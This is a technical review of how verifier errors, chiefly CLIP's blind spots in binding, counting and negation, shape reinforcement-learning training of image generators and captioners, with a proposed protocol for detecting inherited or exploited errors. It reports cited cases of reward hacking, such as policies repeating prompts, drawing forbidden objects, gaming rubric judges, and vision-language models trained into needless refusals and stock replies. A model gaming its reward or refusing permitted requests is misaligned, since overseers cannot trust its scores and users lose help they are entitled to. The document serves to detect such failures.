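Phrases that tend to appear with right answers become more common as right answers do, and the model stopped improving early. A phrase that tends to appear with wrong answers is harmless if it is rare, because training on right answers eliminates it before it can spread. If it is common, it can come to dominate the model's output. The model rewarded for the phrase "reason step by" ended up repeating the prompt instead of answering.

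*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of verifier errors, summarizes this as the conditional advantage times the initial frequency. This product is a useful warning sign but a poor measure. For the four phrases it is +0.033, +0.011, −0.008 and −0.017, yet the third phrase has the best result. It is safer to look at the two factors separately.

The overall error rate is an even worse guide. The "python" error was rare at first. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer errors than one that accepted them on both sides, yet did more harm, apparently because it pushed the model steadily towards overestimates or underestimates. The policy must also be able to produce the trigger. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, and it learned about as well as with a perfect checker.

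Gupta and Joshi find the same pattern across their review. Random errors mostly slow learning, false positives that the policy can trigger lead to stagnation or collapse, and errors it can't trigger do limited damage. But 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used Qwen, a family of open models from Alibaba, and most of the tasks were mathematical. The J rule also has exceptions. A Llama model collapsed when researchers flipped 30% of the rewards at random, although J was still 0.4. In another study, judges that were right 81% of the time or less left the policy worse than before training.

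There is a little evidence from models that work with images. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that adding visual evidence to a reward increased exploitation when a keyword match checked the evidence, and reduced it when a vision-language model did.

These results suggest checking, before an image generator is trained, which of its wrong pictures the verifier scores highly. If many of those pictures share a feature, such as glaring colours, and that feature becomes more common during training, the exploitation view is right. If the generator almost never produces a wrong picture that the verifier scores highly, inheritance is more likely. The near-miss experiment also fits the view that errors stay hidden. By about update 50, the checker was accepting almost every answer, so the model looked nearly perfect by the checker's own score.

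### Does the verifier rank the policy's own outputs correctly?

Most tests of CLIP, including the ranking test in the Mask-GRPO paper, vary the text and not the image. CLIP's poor scores on word order and negation therefore apply fairly directly when it verifies a captioner's output, but less directly when it verifies an image generator's.

In the benchmark by Miranda and colleagues, CLIP's gap between the two directions is widest when the false caption swaps parts of the true one, the kind of difference that depends on binding and word order. The last two columns cover only those sets of two images and two captions, and guessing scores 25% throughout:

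| Model | Right caption for both images, all sets | Right image for both captions, all sets | Right caption, swaps only | Right image, swaps only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 75.8% | 52.4% | 46.5% | 16.2% |
| NegCLIP | 80.7% | 62.0% | 47.1% | 24.2% |
| CLIP fine-tuned on false captions | 78.2% | 62.2% | 54.3% | 25.4% |
| CLIP fine-tuned on false captions and images of them | 88.5% | 71.8% | 62.4% | 32.0% |
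| VQAScore, largest version | 86.2% | 81.9% | 72.1% | 66.3% |

CLIP can score 16.2%, which is below chance, without preferring the wrong image, because a set counts only if CLIP chooses the right image for both captions. If it gets exactly one caption right in all the remaining sets, it is right for 16.2 + 83.8/2, or about 58%, of individual captions, which is the most the result allows. The true figure could be 50% or lower, depending on how often CLIP gets both captions wrong.

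The table also casts doubt on repairs that use only text. Miranda and colleagues fine-tuned one version of CLIP on about three million false captions. It reached 93% on SugarCrepe's captions but was no better at choosing images than a CLIP model fine-tuned on COCO in the ordinary way. Adding images that match the false captions helped more, even with about a tenth as many examples.

This benchmark may understate how well CLIP would do in training, because each set pairs a photograph with a generated picture and CLIP favoured the generated ones. It chose correctly for 83% of captions when the generated picture was right, but for only 69% when the photograph was. In training, the pictures would all come from the generator and share a style, which removes this bias.

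Saxon et al. provide the best evidence for the optimists. They collected 165 prompts, with 4 to 76 images each, and ranked each prompt's images by number of errors. The average rank correlation between CLIPScore and this ranking was 0.71. On errors that generators made naturally, it was 0.69, close to the 0.73 of the best method, which had GPT-4V answer questions about each image. CLIP can evidently rank images for a prompt when some are much worse than others. But the errors include missing objects, which CLIP detects well, so the average could be high even if the correlation for swapped colours were near zero.

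Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* why researchers so often hold the image fixed. Two images for one prompt usually differ in style, quality and content, so a preference between them doesn't show whether the grader noticed the content. CLIP's choices between such images matched people's 57.1% of the time, and the mismatches could reflect different taste as much as poor comprehension.

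Su and colleagues then trained a reward model on a mix of ordinary preferences and pairs of one image with two prompts. Image generators trained with it scored 5.5% higher on GenEval, on average, than those trained with other reward models. Training to choose between prompts therefore also improved the ranking of images. Their reward model was a vision-language model, which processes the image and the prompt together. The weak results of text-only repairs for CLIP suggest that less carries over when a model encodes the image and the prompt separately and compares them only by cosine similarity.

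A developer could answer this question before training by having people label several pictures that the generator drew for the same prompt, then comparing those labels with the verifier's scores. If correct pictures usually outscore wrong ones that differ mainly in binding or number, the generator can learn the skill from the verifier. If they do so only about 50% of the time, inheritance is more likely, and if the rate is well below 50%, exploitation is more likely. The answer can change during training, though. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's.

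### Near-ties, skew and reversal

Nobody has yet compared the effects of CLIP's binding, counting and negation errors in a single training experiment. The rest of this section is inferred from how CLIP scores images and captions, and any invented numbers are labeled.

CLIP gives a score rather than a verdict, but J still applies. Suppose a group contains one right picture and one wrong one. GRPO gives the higher-scoring picture an advantage of +1 and the other −1, however small the gap. If the right picture scores higher with probability A, it wins that often and the wrong one wins the rest of the time, so

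J = A − (1 − A) = 2A − 1

**Binding errors produce near-ties.** With A at 58% or less for swapped captions, J is at most 0.16 and could well be zero. In Kamath and colleagues' study of hard negatives, CLIP scored a photograph of brown grass at 0.236 for "brown grass" and 0.240 for "blue grass". *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) made small changes to the captions of 22,000 images, and the median cosine fell only from 0.303 to 0.294.

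For 43% of those images, the score didn't change. The captions averaged 150 words, but CLIP reads only the first 77 tokens (words or parts of words), and the changes came after that point. A generator trained on prompts that long would get no feedback on anything beyond the limit.

When the verifier's scores are nearly tied, other differences between the pictures decide the result. If the generator's correct pictures also tend to be its clearest ones, J will be slightly positive and binding will slowly improve, as it seems to have done in the *SimpleAR* experiments. If correct pictures are no clearer than incorrect ones, the generator keeps its old error rate, as the derivation for the inheritance view predicts.

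**Counting errors skew the signal.** As in the earlier example of the vases, CLIP may penalize too few objects more than too many. Suppose, for the prompt "four vases", that a picture of four beats a picture of three 80% of the time but beats a picture of five only 40% of the time, and that five beats three 85% of the time. Two pictures with the same number of vases each win half the time. The generator starts with 30% threes, 40% fours and 30% fives:

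| | At the start | After the threes have disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| Share of pictures with three, four and five vases | 30%, 40%, 30% | 0%, 57%, 43% |
| How often a picture of three beats another picture | 28% | – |
| How often a picture of four does | 56% | 46% |
| How often a picture of five does | 65% | 56% |

At the start, right pictures win 56% of the time and wrong ones 46% on average, so accuracy rises. Once the generator stops drawing threes, right pictures win less often than wrong ones, and further training makes it draw too many vases. J goes from positive to negative because the policy changes, even though the verifier stays the same. A short run would therefore support the optimists, and a long one would support the exploitation view. Egashira and colleagues saw a similar effect when their checker accepted near misses on one side only.

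**Negation can reverse the reward.** Take the prompt "a street with no cars". Suppose the generator draws 60 empty streets and 40 streets with cars, and the developer counts any picture above a certain CLIP score as correct. CLIP responds mainly to the word "cars", so 70% of the streets with cars pass and only 30% of the empty ones do. The false-positive rate is 0.7, the false-negative rate is also 0.7, and

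J = 1 − 0.7 − 0.7 = −0.4

The average reward is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.46, with a standard deviation of 0.50. The average advantage is therefore (0.3 − 0.46)/0.50 = −0.32 for an empty street and (0.7 − 0.46)/0.50 = +0.48 for a street with cars. The generator starts out right 60% of the time, but training makes it draw cars more and more often.

It is uncertain whether CLIP behaves this badly with real images. NegBench's scores far below chance come from choosing captions, so they can't show that it does. CLIP's 58% on NegRefCOCOg, the two-image test by Park and colleagues, gives a J of +0.16. But that test's two images are cut-outs of similar things from the same photograph, such as two people, and the rest of the description may help to identify the right one.

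*The Effect of Negation on CLIP in Medical Imaging* (2025), however, used a chest X-ray encoder to search a small set of images. When the query excluded fluid around the lungs, the encoder often returned images that showed it. Reversal is most likely when the excluded thing is the main difference between the images, as with empty and busy streets.

CLIP favours cars whether the prompt says "with cars" or "no cars", so its reward is reversed only for the second prompt. A generator trained on it would learn to draw cars in both cases, rather than the opposite of each prompt. *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts* (Gautam, Bharati and colleagues, 2026) gives a baseline for this from six generators, tested on pairs of prompts, one negated and one not. The excluded thing clearly appeared under both prompts in 8% to 19% of pairs, and almost never under the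 negated prompt alone. *NegT2IBench* (2026) found something similar with eleven generators, where 41.5% of all failures were images showing what the prompt forbade.

Forbidden objects are thus fairly common in generators' pictures before any training with CLIP, and a picture that contains one is always wrong. Egashira and colleagues saw a model collapse under these two conditions. If such objects became more common after training on CLIP's score, that would be strong evidence for exploitation. If they stayed equally common, that would favour inheritance, and a decline would favour the optimists.

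### How long does training last, and where does it start?

Longer training magnifies whatever the verifier's ranking favours. According to Rad and colleagues, a verifier with a positive J eventually teaches as much as a perfect one, only more slowly. With a weak verifier the wait can be long. If p is the share of wrong outputs, the speed of learning is roughly proportional to

J × [p(1 − p)]²

A policy that is right half the time therefore learns about eight times as fast as one that is right 10% of the time. With a J of 0.1 instead of 1, both take roughly ten times as long. If a run ends early, the blind spot will look inherited even if the policy was slowly learning the skill from the verifier.

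In this analysis, a policy that never produces a correct output never learns to produce one. But the analysis treats each prompt separately, and Zhang and Liu's generator carried its skill over to prompts it had never got right. It is unknown whether training with a verifier weaker than their detector would have the same effect.

A KL penalty limits both the damage and the benefit. Rad and colleagues show that the error rate then settles between its starting value and the value it would reach without the penalty. In the empty-streets example, a strong penalty would keep the generator close to 40% cars, while a weak one would let it drift towards 100%. If J is zero, the penalty holds the error rate at its starting value. A heavily penalized run will therefore look like inheritance whatever the verifier's errors are, which makes it a poor test of the other views.

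Adding a better verifier can offset the bad one, but how often it is needed depends on the error. When Egashira and colleagues used a perfect verifier for one update in ten, the models trained with "Certainly" or near misses recovered most of their lost progress. The "python" models still collapsed unless the perfect verifier handled every second update.

The policy's earlier training can also produce gains that have nothing to do with the verifier. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised a Qwen model's score on a mathematics benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Other model families gained little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but one explanation is that the model had already seen many of the benchmark's problems.

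Some generators improved at colours and counting after training with CLIP. Training the same generators on random scores instead would show how much of the gain came from CLIP. If random scores worked nearly as well, CLIP contributed little and the generators already had the skill. If only CLIP's scores worked, and the gain extended to prompts on which CLIP ranks the pictures wrongly, that would be the best evidence so far for the optimists' view.

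## How to test a trained model for its verifier's errors

To check whether an image generator trained on CLIP's score now makes CLIP's mistakes, a developer can use the test below, which measures the errors CLIP detects separately from those it misses and compares the generator with copies trained on other scores. An overall benchmark score isn't enough, because the errors CLIP detects may become rarer while those it misses stay as common or become more common. Nobody seems to have run the whole test on a CLIP-trained model, but researchers have tried most of its parts in published experiments.

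### Step 1: Sort minimal pairs by what the verifier detects

Start with prompts that each test one skill. Every prompt needs some right pictures and some wrong ones that differ from them only in that skill:

| Skill | Prompt | What the wrong picture shows |
|---|---|---|
| Word order | a dog chasing a cat | a cat chasing a dog |
| Binding | a red cube on a blue ball | a blue cube on a red ball |
| Counting | four vases | five vases |
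| Negation | a street with no cars | the same street with cars |

The best source of pictures is the untrained generator, because the verifier will have to rank pictures like these during training. A tester can draw about 30 per prompt and have people mark each one right or wrong. If the generator makes only right pictures or only wrong ones, the tester can render an altered prompt from the same starting noise, so that most of the scene stays the same. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* made 1,212 pairs of pictures this way in five GPU-hours. People still have to check the results, since the change in the prompt may not appear in the picture.

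The test for a captioner keeps the picture fixed and varies the caption. *Perturb, Repair, Verify* (Huang, Du and Snoek, 2026) describes a recipe that prevents careless edits. A model outputs the type of edit (object, attribute, count or relation), the words to change and their replacement, and a simple program makes the change. The program rejects the edit if the words don't appear exactly once in the caption or if the replacement changes nothing. Negation isn't one of the four types, so caption pairs that test it need to be written separately.

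Next, the developer scores the pictures with the verifier. For each prompt, they compare every right picture with every wrong one and find how often the right picture scores higher. A prompt is *visible* if this happens at least 75% of the time and *blind* if it happens 55% of the time or less. The developer leaves out the prompts in between. The cut-offs are a matter of judgement, but the developer should fix them before looking at the trained model. Marking the blind prompts on which the wrong picture usually scores higher also helps, because exploitation is most likely there.

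*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* split its altered captions in a similar way, ranking them by how much CLIP's cosine similarity fell. It treated the quarter with the largest drops, 0.008 or more, as visible to CLIP and a quarter with almost no drop as blind, then trained a small reward model on each. The two models' overall scores on a general benchmark were almost equal, at 59.7% and 60.3%, which hid a difference in judging hallucinations, where the model trained on blind pairs scored 72.0% and the other 78.4%. However, this experiment split training data for a reward model, not test items for a policy.

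The pairs in its blind quarter don't measure how well CLIP understands colours or numbers, because the team drew them from captions in which the change came after CLIP's 77-token limit. A tester should keep every text well under that limit. To check that the encoder read the key word, the tester can replace it with an unrelated one, such as "red" with "wooden". If the score is identical to the last decimal, the encoder probably didn't read that part.

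Visible and blind prompts should test the same skill, such as counting. The starting error rate should be measured on different pictures from those used to sort the prompts, because an unusual batch would otherwise distort both the sorting and the measured rate.

### Step 2: Train controls and grade every model

Comparing the generator before and after training shows what changed, but not whether the verifier's errors caused the change. To test that, the developer needs at least one control, a copy of the starting model trained on the same prompts with the same settings but a different score.

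One control is to train the model on uninformative scores. In GRPO, the developer can shuffle each group's scores among its pictures, which keeps the sizes of the advantages but removes their connection to the pictures. Any improvement then comes from something other than the verifier's judgement. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* reports such an improvement in a small vision-language model trained by direct preference optimization on pairs of its own answers. When a reward model picked the pairs, the share of the trained model's captions that mentioned an absent object fell from 44.6% to 39.0%. With randomly labelled pairs it fell to 41.2%, so more than half of the improvement didn't depend on the reward model's choices.

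A model trained on shuffled scores may hardly change, so it is a poor comparison for one that has changed a lot. The other control is therefore a model trained with a repaired verifier. The repaired verifier could be a fine-tuned encoder if it ranks the pictures from Step 1 correctly, which needs checking because many repairs work better on captions than on images. If no encoder does, a larger vision-language model can supply the scores.

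Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built such a comparison for text. They trained a 4-billion-parameter language model on a larger model's judgements, then repeated the training with a bonus of 0.5 for some irrelevant feature. These are the results on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions:

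| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| None | 42.8 |
| Judge without an added bonus | 47.4 |
| Bonus for certain words | 44.4 |
| Bonus for phrases of blessing | 43.2 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 36.1 |

The model rewarded for certain words improved by 1.6 points, while the control in the second row improved by 4.6. Without the control, the 1.6-point gain would look like a modest success.

Researchers have also swapped the verifiers of models that work with images. *Synthetic Curriculum Reinforces Compositional Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) trained the same generator with each of four vision-language models as the grader, and the generator's average score ranged from 57.2% to 66.6%. *From Structural Feedback to Prompt Policies* (2026) removed every CLIP-based part from the training of a model that rewrites prompts. The model's score for getting the scene right fell by 0.94 points,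 to 79.8, with a spread of about 0.4 between training runs. The small effect isn't surprising, because CLIP had played only a supporting role in that reward. The paper's use of three random seeds is worth copying, because with one run per verifier, a one-point difference could be luck.

The same graders should then score all the models, and no grader should have played a part in training or share the verifier's encoder. Large vision-language models are the obvious choice, but they also make mistakes. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, on pictures edited to contain an error, such as a wrong colour, a changed number of objects or a car the prompt had excluded. When these graders scored one picture at a time with a plain instruction, they gave the original and the faulty version the same score in 46%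 to 55% of cases. When they compared the two versions on set criteria, they failed to prefer the original in only 18% to 26% of cases.

Khan and colleagues therefore recommend comparing pictures in pairs. But when they tested harmless edits, the same graders preferred the original in 81% to 89% of cases, more often than when the edit introduced an error. The graders may partly have been reacting to signs of editing. A tester should include harmless edits too, and trust a grader only if it reacts more strongly to real errors than to harmless edits.

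Adding more graders helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate. If k judges make errors with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1) ρ)

independent judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, that comes to 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, and the best judge did about as well alone as the whole panel. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were worth 3.5, and that changing the model family, the prompt style or the training seed did not remove the shared errors. Both studies used text, but there is no obvious reason to expect graders of pictures to be more independent.

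People therefore need to label a random sample from each model, including pictures on which the graders agree, without knowing which model drew them. The sample can also correct the graders' figures. Suppose a grader flags a share s of the wrong pictures and, by mistake, a share f of the right ones. If the true error rate is e, the share it flags is s·e + f·(1 − e), so

e = (share flagged − f) / (s − f)

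In an invented example, the grader flags 25% of the pictures both before and after training. Before training, it flags 80% of the wrong pictures (s = 0.80) and 5% of the correct ones (f = 0.05), which gives a true error rate of 27%. If training leads the generator to make errors that the grader misses more often, s might fall to 0.60. With f unchanged, the same 25% would then mean a true error rate of 36%. The developer therefore has to estimate s and f separately for each model, and for blind and visible prompts.

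### Step 3: Compare the change on blind and visible items

The main result is a difference between two changes:

D = (blind error after − blind error before) − (visible error after − visible error before)

If training on the verifier's score corrects only the errors that the verifier detects, D will be positive. Suppose the generator starts with an error rate of 30% on both groups. These invented outcomes show how to interpret the result:

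| Blind error after training | Visible error after training | D, in points | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 12% | +18 | Inheritance: the errors remain where the verifier is blind |
| 48% | 12% | +36 | Exploitation, with real gains elsewhere |
| 48% | 30% | +18 | Exploitation, without gains elsewhere |
| 12% | 12% | 0 | Neither: the skill carries over to blind items |
| 48% | 48% | 0 | Neither: the generator has become worse in general |

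A report should give the two changes behind D as well as D itself, because a D of +18 can mean inheritance or exploitation, and a D of zero can mean success or general damage. A rise in blind errors counts as exploitation only if the wrong pictures that became more common also score higher than right pictures for the same prompt. If they don't, the rise is more likely to be a side effect of training.

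The controls show how much of D is due to the verifier. Suppose the actual run ends at 30% and 12%, so D is +18, and the run with the repaired verifier ends at 14% and 12%, so D is +2. The 16-point difference is good evidence that the verifier's blindness held the generator back. If the repaired run instead ended at 27% and 12%, its D would be +15, which would mean the blind prompts are harder for this generator to learn whichever verifier grades them.

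Different starting error rates can distort the comparison. If training halves errors in both groups, from 60% to 30% on blind prompts and from 20% to 10% on visible ones, D is −20, even though both groups improved by the same proportion. The best solution is to choose blind and visible prompts that have similar error rates before training. If that is impossible, the developer can compare the odds of an error instead of the percentages, though the two methods may disagree when the starting rates are far apart.

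Testers can check whether errors are hidden by running the developer's usual benchmark on the same pictures. If the benchmark detects fewer errors on the blind prompts than before, but people find just as many, the errors are hidden in the benchmark results.

A result of zero is convincing only if the test could have found something. The developer can check this by planting an error in the verifier, such as a small bonus for pictures with a number written in them, then training a model with that verifier and running the whole test on it. Wang and colleagues tried eight combinations of planted bonus and task. The model exploited six of them, starting between step 68 and step 478. It never exploited the other two, possibly because it hardly ever produced the rewarded feature by chance. A short run with no sign of exploitation therefore doesn't prove that the verifier is safe, and testing several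 checkpoints is worthwhile.

### Step 4: Check whether the verifier and the policy fail on the same items

Another way to look for inheritance is to ask whether the verifier and the policy make mistakes on the same prompts, and whether they do so more often after training. The usual measure is *error consistency*, which *Beyond accuracy* (2020) introduced to compare the mistakes of neural networks and people. It marks each of the two as right or wrong on every item and calculates

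κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two systems agree on an item when both are right or both are wrong. The expected agreement is how often two independent systems with the same accuracies would agree by chance. A κ of 0 means that their errors overlap no more than chance would predict, and a κ of 1 means that they make errors on exactly the same items.

The measure, κ, depends on accuracy as well as overlap, so training can raise or lower it just by changing the policy's accuracy. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) show in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that κ can't be high when two systems differ greatly in accuracy. They recommend choosing items so that the reference system, here the verifier, is right on exactly half. Then κ equals the share of outcomes that the policy would have to copy from the verifier to produce the overlap.

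With such a balanced set, the expected agreement is always 50%, and the formula reduces to

κ = policy's error rate where the verifier is wrong − policy's error rate where it is right

If the blind items are those the verifier gets wrong and the visible items are the rest, the change in κ equals D. In the first row of the table above, the generator makes no new errors on blind items, and κ rises from 0 to 0.18 only because its errors on visible items disappear. A rise in κ is therefore not enough to show that the generator learned its errors from the verifier.

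Shared-error analysis is more useful with a second encoder that is about as accurate as the verifier but wasn't used in training. For example, a developer who trains a model with CLIP as the verifier can calculate κ between the model's errors and those of both CLIP and SigLIP. If the overlap rises much more with CLIP than with SigLIP, this suggests that CLIP's own errors are the source. A similar rise with both may mean that some prompts are hard for all the models.

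Klein and colleagues also show how to attach a margin of error to κ. The method is to draw a new sample of the same size from the items, with replacement, recalculate κ, repeat this at least a thousand times, and report the range containing the middle 95% of the results. In their simulations, the range was still about 0.2 wide with 400 items. When they applied the method to published comparisons of vision models with people, many of the reported differences between models were too small to be reliable.

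No published study seems to have compared a contrastive verifier's errors with those of its policy item by item. *Eyes Wide Shut?* comes closest, because it correlates CLIP's scores with those of language models on nine types of question. But CLIP was a component of those models, not their verifier, and its score for each type came from only 15 pairs of pictures, so one pair could move it by almost 7 points. Luo and colleagues tested their verifier on ten counting prompts but didn't check whether Show-o failed on the prompts that CLIP misjudged.

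### Step 5: Count what the outputs leave out

To catch a policy that has only learned to avoid the subject, the developer should record how often the outputs mention numbers, relations and absences. Take an invented captioner:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Captions that give a number | 40% | 15% |
| Share of those numbers that are wrong | 30% | 40% |
| Captions with a wrong number | 12% | 6% |

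The captioner has become worse at counting, but errors appear to have halved in the last row because it counts less often. Questions such as "How many dogs are there?" or "Is there a cat in this picture?" test a skill directly. They are essential for testing negation, which ordinary captions hardly ever contain.

Shorter outputs don't always explain an improvement. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, captions became 7% shorter after training on pairs the reward model picked. But the share of mentioned objects that weren't in the picture also fell, from 8.3% to 7.9%, which wouldn't happen if words were cut at random.

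An image generator can avoid a test by making the relevant part of the picture small, blurred or hidden behind something else. Graders should put such pictures in a separate category. If 20% of the pictures are wrong and another 12% are impossible to judge, the error rate is between 20% and 32%. Measuring how many objects the pictures contain and how much the objects overlap is also useful, because a drop in either suggests that the generator has simplified its scenes.

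### How many items the test needs

Small differences take many items to detect. To have an 80% chance of finding a real difference between error rates p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For rates of 50% and 55%, this gives about 1,560 independent items per group. D combines four error rates instead of two, so detecting a D of 5 points takes about 3,100 items per group when the rates are near 50%. Larger effects take far fewer items, about 180 per group for the invented D of +18.

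Using the same prompts before and after training usually reduces the number of prompts needed. If only 20% of the results switch between right and wrong, about 620 prompts are enough to detect a change of 5 points. The reduction is smaller for image generators, because the same model often produces different images from the same prompt.

Pictures generated from the same prompt are not independent items. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) argues that if a verifier's errors are concentrated in particular categories of problem, they should be correlated within a group, because all the outputs in the group belong to the same category. The same reasoning applies to a generator that does worse on some prompts than others. With m pictures per prompt and a correlation of ρ between their errors, the required number of pictures grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For four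 pictures per prompt and a correlation of 0.4, the factor is 2.2, so a test that would need 1,560 independent items needs about 3,430 pictures, from 858 prompts. Adding prompts is therefore usually better than generating more pictures for each one.

### Failures that training newly rewards

D compares averages, but a developer may also want to know whether the outputs whose scores went up are the ones that went wrong. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* introduced the *Newly Rewarded Failure Rate* (NRFR) to measure this. NRFR is the share of the trained model's outputs that an independent judge considers reward hacking, counting only items on which the trained model earns a higher reward than the starting model. The paper compares NRFR with the reward-hacking rate for all outputs.

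The team trained Qwen3-VL models of four sizes to look at a picture and a request, then either answer or refuse. One reward considered only whether refusing suited the risk level of the request. It favoured refusal in doubtful cases. Another gave less weight to refusing and also compared the wording with a reference answer. A much larger Qwen3-VL model, which took no part in this training, judged the outputs on 320 clear-cut requests. It classed these shares of all outputs as hacking, mostly needless refusals and stock replies:

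| Model size (parameters) | Reward for refusing or answering | Reward that also uses a reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% |

For the smallest and largest models, NRFR was higher than these overall rates under both rewards. Yao and colleagues conclude that training created new failures as well as leaving old ones in place.

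NRFR doesn't fully support that conclusion, because it also counts items the starting model already got wrong. Suppose a model gets the same 60 of 100 items right before and after training, and the same 40 wrong. The reward rises on 50 items, including 30 of the wrong ones. NRFR is then 60%, compared with an overall failure rate of 40%, even though training only increased the reward for existing failures and created no new ones.

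A stricter measure is the share of items the model passed before training that it now fails with a higher reward. In the example, that share is zero. This measure also needs a correction, because outputs vary by chance. A generator that gets a prompt right 70% of the time will fail 30% of second attempts without any training. The developer can estimate the effect of chance by drawing a second set of pictures from the starting model and applying the same measure to it. If 15% of the passed items fail with a higher reward on the second draw, and 24% do after training, training accounts for about 9 percentage points. Calculating this separately for blind and visible items shows whether the new failures are concentrated where the verifier is blind.

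### Warning signs during training

A verifier may become less accurate during training because the policy's outputs change. Gupta and Joshi describe a reward model that resisted direct attempts to fool it but was still exploited by a policy during reinforcement learning. It therefore makes sense to repeat a small version of the test at regular checkpoints, re-sorting some of the trained model's pictures into visible and blind.

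Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, monitored training with *reference verifiers*, stronger graders that never supply the reward. They trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to answer medical and science questions, using a training verifier that checked each answer against a list of criteria. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria it had newly marked as met and measured how many all three reference verifiers (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) rejected.

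With the weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, the share of rejected credits rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With a stronger verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 28% with no upward trend. A developer using CLIP could measure the same share among pictures whose scores have newly passed a threshold.

In about a third of the cases where credit was wrongly given, the answer met only some parts of a multi-part criterion. The weak and strong verifiers made much the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions, which suggests that the reference verifiers might share some of them, as Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge.

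They also propose a signal that needs no outside grader, the *self-internalization gap*. The policy writes answers with the criteria included in its prompt, and the researchers then calculate how probable those answers are with and without the criteria:

gap = average of [log p(answer | question) − log p(answer | question, criteria)]

Each log probability is an average per token. The gap is normally negative, and it moves towards zero as the policy's answers become more like those it would give if it could see the criteria. Across four runs, the gap's correlation with the reference verifiers' score was between 0.91 and 0.97. With the weak verifier, the training score kept rising until about the end of the run, while the gap peaked within 100 steps of the reference score's peak. The developers could therefore have used the gap to decide when to stop training. However, each combination of verifier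 and subject had only one run, and all the tasks involved text.

The gap would be easier to adapt to a captioner than to an image generator, because many generators don't provide exact probabilities for their pictures. The gap can also close without any improvement in counting, one of CLIP's blind spots. If the policy can't count even when given criteria that require it, the answers it writes with those criteria will also be wrong. The gap can help researchers decide when to stop training, but it can't replace the comparison of blind and visible items.

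A developer should also ask people which outputs they prefer overall, without giving them a list of criteria. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on medical questions with the stronger verifier, judges drawn from three models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when they used the criteria. Judges from the same three models preferred the original on 78.4% when they assessed overall quality without the criteria. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. A test limited to word order, binding, counting and negation could miss such a decline.
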